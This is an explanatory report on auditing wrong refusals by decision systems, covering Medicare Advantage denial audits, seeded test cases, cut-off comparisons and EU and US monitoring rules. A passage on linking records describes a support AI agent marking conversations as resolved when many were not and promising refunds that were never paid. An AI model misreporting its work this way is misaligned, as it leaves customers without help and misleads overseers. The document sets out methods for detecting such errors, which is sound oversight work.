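### Judging a random sample of refusals again

An audit sample is a random sample of past decisions that independent reviewers reassess in depth. Ideally, they get the same file the system had but don't see its answer, because automation bias would make them more likely to agree with it. The organisation uses the rate at which reviewers disagree with the system to estimate how many of all the system's decisions they would disagree with. An audit of refusals provides the labels that selective labelling leaves out.

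The best-documented example comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Many members choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers them for a fixed payment per person. Insurers keep more of that payment if they refuse care, so the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked whether their refusals followed Medicare's rules.

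HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled 500 of the nearly 283,000 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Half were denials of prior authorisation, which a doctor requests before giving care, and half were denials of payment for care already given. Investigators dropped 70 ineligible cases, such as duplicate claims. Billing experts checked the rest, and 162 cases that depended on medical need also went to a doctor. A denied service counted as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed that it was.

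| | Prior authorisation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials that week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Denials judged again | 247 | 183 |
| Share that met the rules for approval | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The investigators estimated that in that week the insurers had denied 1,631 requests for care that met Medicare's rules. About four in five of those denials still stood three months later. In the sample, insurers had reversed every such denial that somebody had appealed, so nobody had appealed the ones that still stood, and complaint and appeal records would have missed them.

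The audit also shows that the success rate of appeals can be very different from the error rate. HHS OIG had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The audit covered different years, and not every successful appeal reveals an error, but applying that 75% to all denials would probably have overstated the error rate several times over.

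The confidence intervals are wide partly because of how the investigators sampled. They took a smaller share of cases from insurers that had issued many denials, to avoid burdening them, and gave each of those cases more weight. In the sample, 31 payment denials from one insurer represented about 66,600, or more than 2,100 each. One more error among those 31 would have raised the overall estimate by 1.3 percentage points.

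### What counts as a wrong denial

According to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), the insurers' trade association, AHIP, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of prior authorisation requests in 2018. The reviewers disagreed with 33 of the 247 denials. Because the sample was random, 33 cases are enough for a rough estimate, and the confidence interval already allows for the small number. The 95% approval rate helps estimate how common wrong denials are among all requests. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, about 0.7% of all requests end in a wrong denial, which a dashboard could show as 99.3% success.

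A better objection is that some of these denials may have been allowed. One insurer refused an MRI scan for a 69-year-old whose hand still hurt five months after a fall, because its own criteria required an X-ray first. Medicare's rules don't require one, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told the investigators that insurers could add criteria that did not contradict Medicare's. CMS's guidance was too vague for the investigators to tell which denials it would have accepted. The 13% is therefore the share of denials for care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, not necessarily the share that broke the law.

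The reviewers also saw the insurer's reasons and knew that every case was a denial, which could have biased them in either direction. Requiring three doctors to agree that care was necessary probably lowered the estimate. An organisation that audits itself can avoid the reviewer bias by mixing approved cases into the sample and hiding the original decisions.

Auditing a single case can also lead to many others. One insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, so a $108 claim looked as if it came from outside the insurer's network. The insurer found the mistake only after the investigators asked for the file, and then reported that the mistake might have affected 163 other claims.

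### What an audit without errors proves

Suppose reviewers judge 300 random refusals again and find no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call this the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of cases checked

For an organisation with 300,000 refusals, a 1% error rate would mean 3,000 people wrongly refused. To lower the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the organisation would have to check 3,000 cases and find no errors. If each case takes half an hour and an hour costs $40, checking 300 cases costs $6,000 and checking 3,000 costs $60,000.

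The number of errors an audit finds depends on which decisions the organisation samples. The invented issuer from the first section wrongly declines 500 of 100,000 payments a day. A random sample of 300 from all its payments would contain an average of 1.5 wrongly declined payments, with a 22% chance of containing none. A random sample of 300 from its 580 declined payments would contain about 259.

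A card issuer can ask the cardholder whether she attempted a declined payment, since its own records don't show whether the payment was genuine. Asking costs much less than accepting suspicious payments at random, though some people won't reply. A refused loan applicant can't say whether she would have repaid, so an auditor can check only whether the lender followed its own rules.

Auditors also make mistakes, and when real errors are rare, auditors' mistakes can account for most of the errors they report. If 2% of refusals are wrong, and auditors recognise 90% of those but also object to 5% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of 6.7% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05). A second independent review of some cases, which HHS OIG also used, shows how often auditors disagree.

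### Newer reviews of Medicare denials

In June 2026, the inspector general published two more reports on Medicare Advantage, covering requests for care after a hospital stay by members of 19 insurers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The figures are for June 2024.

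| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

These reports use appeal records, and nobody reviewed a random sample of the denials again. About 18% of the nursing facility denials were appealed, and insurers overturned 95% of those, so they overturned about 17% of all the denials and upheld about 1%. The other 82% were not appealed. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere between 17% and 99%.

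Even the lower figure is uncertain. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the case from going to independent reviewers, because losing there hurts its quality rating. Some reversals may therefore not be admissions of error. According to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*, the inspector general could not determine whether the denials were appropriate and plans to examine a sample of case files.

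Insurers' supporters also say the figures are out of date. The head of Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group, told MedCity News (2026) that insurers had since dropped roughly 6.5 million prior authorisations across their markets. Fewer people would then be refused, but that doesn't show whether the remaining refusals are right.

Some audits do not examine decisions. In November 2026 UnitedHealth, whose plans cover more than 48 million people, published a review of how its insurance arm writes the criteria for approving care. The review found few faults but, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) notes in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, it left out how the company applies those criteria. Good criteria are necessary, but they would not have helped the cancer patient in the 2022 sample whose insurer refused to pay for radiation treatment because a reviewer had overlooked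 the approval in the file.

### Planting cases with known answers

An audit sample measures the errors that remain after review. An organisation can measure how many errors human reviewers catch by planting cases with known errors among the real ones.

Airports use planted cases to test baggage screeners. Software adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. It then shows the screener a message that the item was a test, so nobody has to search the passenger's luggage for it.

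Seeded cases could settle a question that the dashboard in an earlier example left open. Reviewers there handled 1,000 recommendations a day and changed 15, all of them wrong. Either the system made 50 errors and they caught 30%, or it made 19 and they caught 79%. Suppose the organisation plants five wrong recommendations a day for 20 working days, and reviewers catch 30 of the 100. It can then estimate:

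errors by the system = real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

This gives 15 / 0.30 = 50 errors a day, of which 35 get through. The share caught has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the system might make from 38 to 71 errors a day. That range still rules out the more favorable explanation, in which only four errors a day get through.

The test takes reviewers only ten minutes a day, but somebody has to prepare convincing cases. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. People who invent errors tend to choose obvious ones, and they can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Real errors from past audits, with the names and dates changed, are a better source.

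Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. A case might have an unusual customer number or arrive at the same time each day, or a reviewer might have seen it a month earlier. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the planted cases and catch all of those, but catch only 30% of the rest. The measured catch rate rises to 65%, and the estimate of errors that get through falls from 35 a day to about 8. To check for this, the organisation can compare the catch rate for new planted cases with the rate for reused ones. It can also send planted cases at random times through the same channel as real ones.

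Planted cases can change how people work even if nobody recognises them. The breast-screening study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggested that reviewers may flag more cases when problems are common. Planting five errors a day would make little difference in a system that already makes 50 a day, but it would make errors six times as common in a system that makes one. If this keeps reviewers alert, it may be worth doing for that reason alone, but the measured catch rate would then overstate the rate on days without planted cases.

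The organisation also has to remove every planted case before it has consequences. Otherwise, if a reviewer approves a planted wrong refusal, a real person could receive a refusal letter.

An issuer can test its software in a similar way by giving employees ordinary cards and asking them to make honest but unusual purchases. It would know that every decline was wrong. However, the test would show only how the system treats purchases like theirs.

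### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

None of these methods measures how a refusal affects a customer afterwards. If a system refuses everyone above a fixed score, the organisation can estimate this effect without randomising decisions by comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. For example, if a card issuer's cutoff is 80, payments that score 79.9 and 80.1 are nearly alike, but the issuer declines only the second. If the share of customers who leave jumps at exactly that cutoff, the refusal is the likely cause.

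The issuer needs each payment's score, the decision and a record of whether the customer left in the following year. Suppose it finds the following:

| Fraud score | Decision | Customers who left within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 75 | Accepted | 10.4% |
| 75 to 80 | Accepted | 10.8% |
| 80 to 85 | Declined | 14.2% |
| 85 to 90 | Declined | 14.6% |

Attrition rises slowly with the score even where the decision stays the same, perhaps because people who travel a lot make more unusual payments and also move house more often. The issuer therefore extends the trend on each side to a score of exactly 80 instead of simply subtracting 10.8% from 14.2%. This gives 11.0% from below and 14.0% from above, a jump of 3 percentage points.

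The issuer finds the effect on honest customers as it would after a lottery, by dividing the jump by the share of declined payments that were honest. It can estimate that share from payments just below the cut-off, which it accepted and whose outcomes it knows. If the jump is 3 points and the share is 60%, the effect on each wrongly declined customer is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. Fraud among the accepted payments probably makes this estimate slightly too low, as it does with a lottery.

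This method can reveal, as a lottery can, customer loss that an exit survey would record as price-related, and it dilutes that loss much less than the overall attrition rate does. Unlike a lottery, it lets no additional fraud through, and the issuer can apply it to old records.

The result, however, applies only near the cut-off. It provides no information about customers whose payments regularly score 95, who may have the most reason to leave. If the issuer has used other cut-offs, it can repeat the comparison there. The comparison also requires many customers with scores close to 80. A lottery could detect a 3-point difference with about 1,900 people in each group, but a threshold comparison usually requires several times as many because the issuer also has to estimate the two trends.

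The comparison fails if people can choose their side of the cutoff. A loan officer who likes an applicant might round up her income until she passes. Applicants who barely passed would then differ from those who barely failed, and there would probably be suspiciously many of them, which an analyst can check. A customer whose card payment is declined might retry with a smaller amount and get a lower score, so the issuer should use her first attempt. Nothing else should change at the cutoff. If payments scoring above 80 also trigger a phone call from the fraud team, the jump includes the effect of the call.

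### Linking records from different departments

Many systems have no score to compare. A support department that counts a case as a success when the customer stops replying can instead check whether the customer came back through another channel.

A reply in evidueMaker's thread on Fin's user forum explains how to do this. The business exports every conversation that Fin marked as resolved, with the customer's email address or ID and the time. It also exports contacts from its email, phone and other chat systems. After putting addresses and phone numbers into one format, it matches the records by customer and flags any contact within 72 hours, then repeats this for seven days. Somebody then reads a sample of the flagged contacts to separate those about the old problem from those about new ones.

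The reply contains no results, so the following figures are invented. In an earlier example, the issuer's AI agent was credited with 800 resolutions, 200 of which were false.

| Time after the resolution | Customers who made contact again | Of those, about the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | 60 | 50 |
| Within 7 days | 110 | 80 |

A search over the longer period catches 30 more false resolutions but also 20 unrelated questions, so somebody has to read the messages to tell them apart. At least 80 of the 800 resolutions, or 10%, were false. The true figure is 25%, because another 120 customers with unsolved problems gave up or came back later.

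Matching errors also affect the count. A customer who chats from her work address and then calls from her husband's phone looks like two people, so the business misses that she came back. The check should include customers who thanked the agent because, as Osmundsen pointed out, even a confirmed resolution can turn out to be false.

Comparing promised refunds with payment records identifies unpaid customers even if they never contact the issuer again. Suppose the agent told 400 customers that a refund was on its way, and ten days later the billing system shows only 390 of those refunds. The issuer can pay the other ten customers without waiting for them to notice. This check takes little work and catches nearly every broken promise, but it misses customers who deserved a refund and were never promised one.

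The technical work may be easier than deciding whose job it is. One experienced user in the thread thought repeat contacts mattered more to the team that looks after customer accounts than to the support department. If the support department pays for Fin and the accounts team handles the consequences, neither may have much reason to link the records. Several people in the thread, including evidueMaker, were building or considering products for such checks, so they had an interest in presenting the problem as large.

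The issuer can link declined payments to closed accounts in the same way. But it still needs a fair comparison, such as the one at the cut-off, to estimate how many closures the declines caused.

### The EU's duty to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale by actively and systematically collecting data on how they perform throughout their life. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance.

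This duty could uncover harm that nobody reports, because a provider has to look for data and not just wait for complaints. But the Act does not specifically require audit samples or seeded cases. A provider might rely on data from the organisations that use its system, and those organisations may never have recorded what happened to the people they refused. Solozobov argues that such monitoring rules assume access to outcomes that don't exist yet when labels arrive late. Under selective labels, those outcomes may never exist.

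The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents covers fewer harms. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. If a hiring model rejects an applicant because of her sex, that may be such a breach, but the provider has nothing to report until somebody discovers the pattern in the model's decisions.

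The credit scoring entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The invented issuer could therefore wrongly decline 500 payments a day, and neither duty would apply.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

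### American guidance for banks and oversight of Medicare

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. It recommends that banks compare a model's output with real outcomes, monitor its performance, and have independent experts challenge it.

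A bank could use these principles to justify an audit of its refusals, particularly if it suspects that it is losing customers by refusing them. But the principles emphasize financial consequences, so the bank has less reason to look for harm that falls only on the applicant. Under the guidance, the comparison with outcomes also depends on the available data, which leaves out refused applicants.

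The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, though banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Wells Fargo's mortgage tool might have qualified for that exclusion, since its known fault was a wrong fee in a calculation.

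The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models.

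Medicare's regulator, CMS, can find inappropriate denials more directly because it can demand the case files. Its auditors already examine a sample of each audited insurer's denials. But when HHS OIG described these audits in 2022, CMS did not use them to calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

CMS also lacks routine data on individual requests. The HHS inspector general recommended in June 2026 that CMS collect these data regularly, including the type of service and any contractor involved, and lists the recommendation as not yet implemented. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data by plan and service and expects to require them from 2027, but that they will not be available for several years. The data could show which insurers refuse unusually often. CMS would still need independent doctors to re-review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody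 appeals, to find out how many are wrong.
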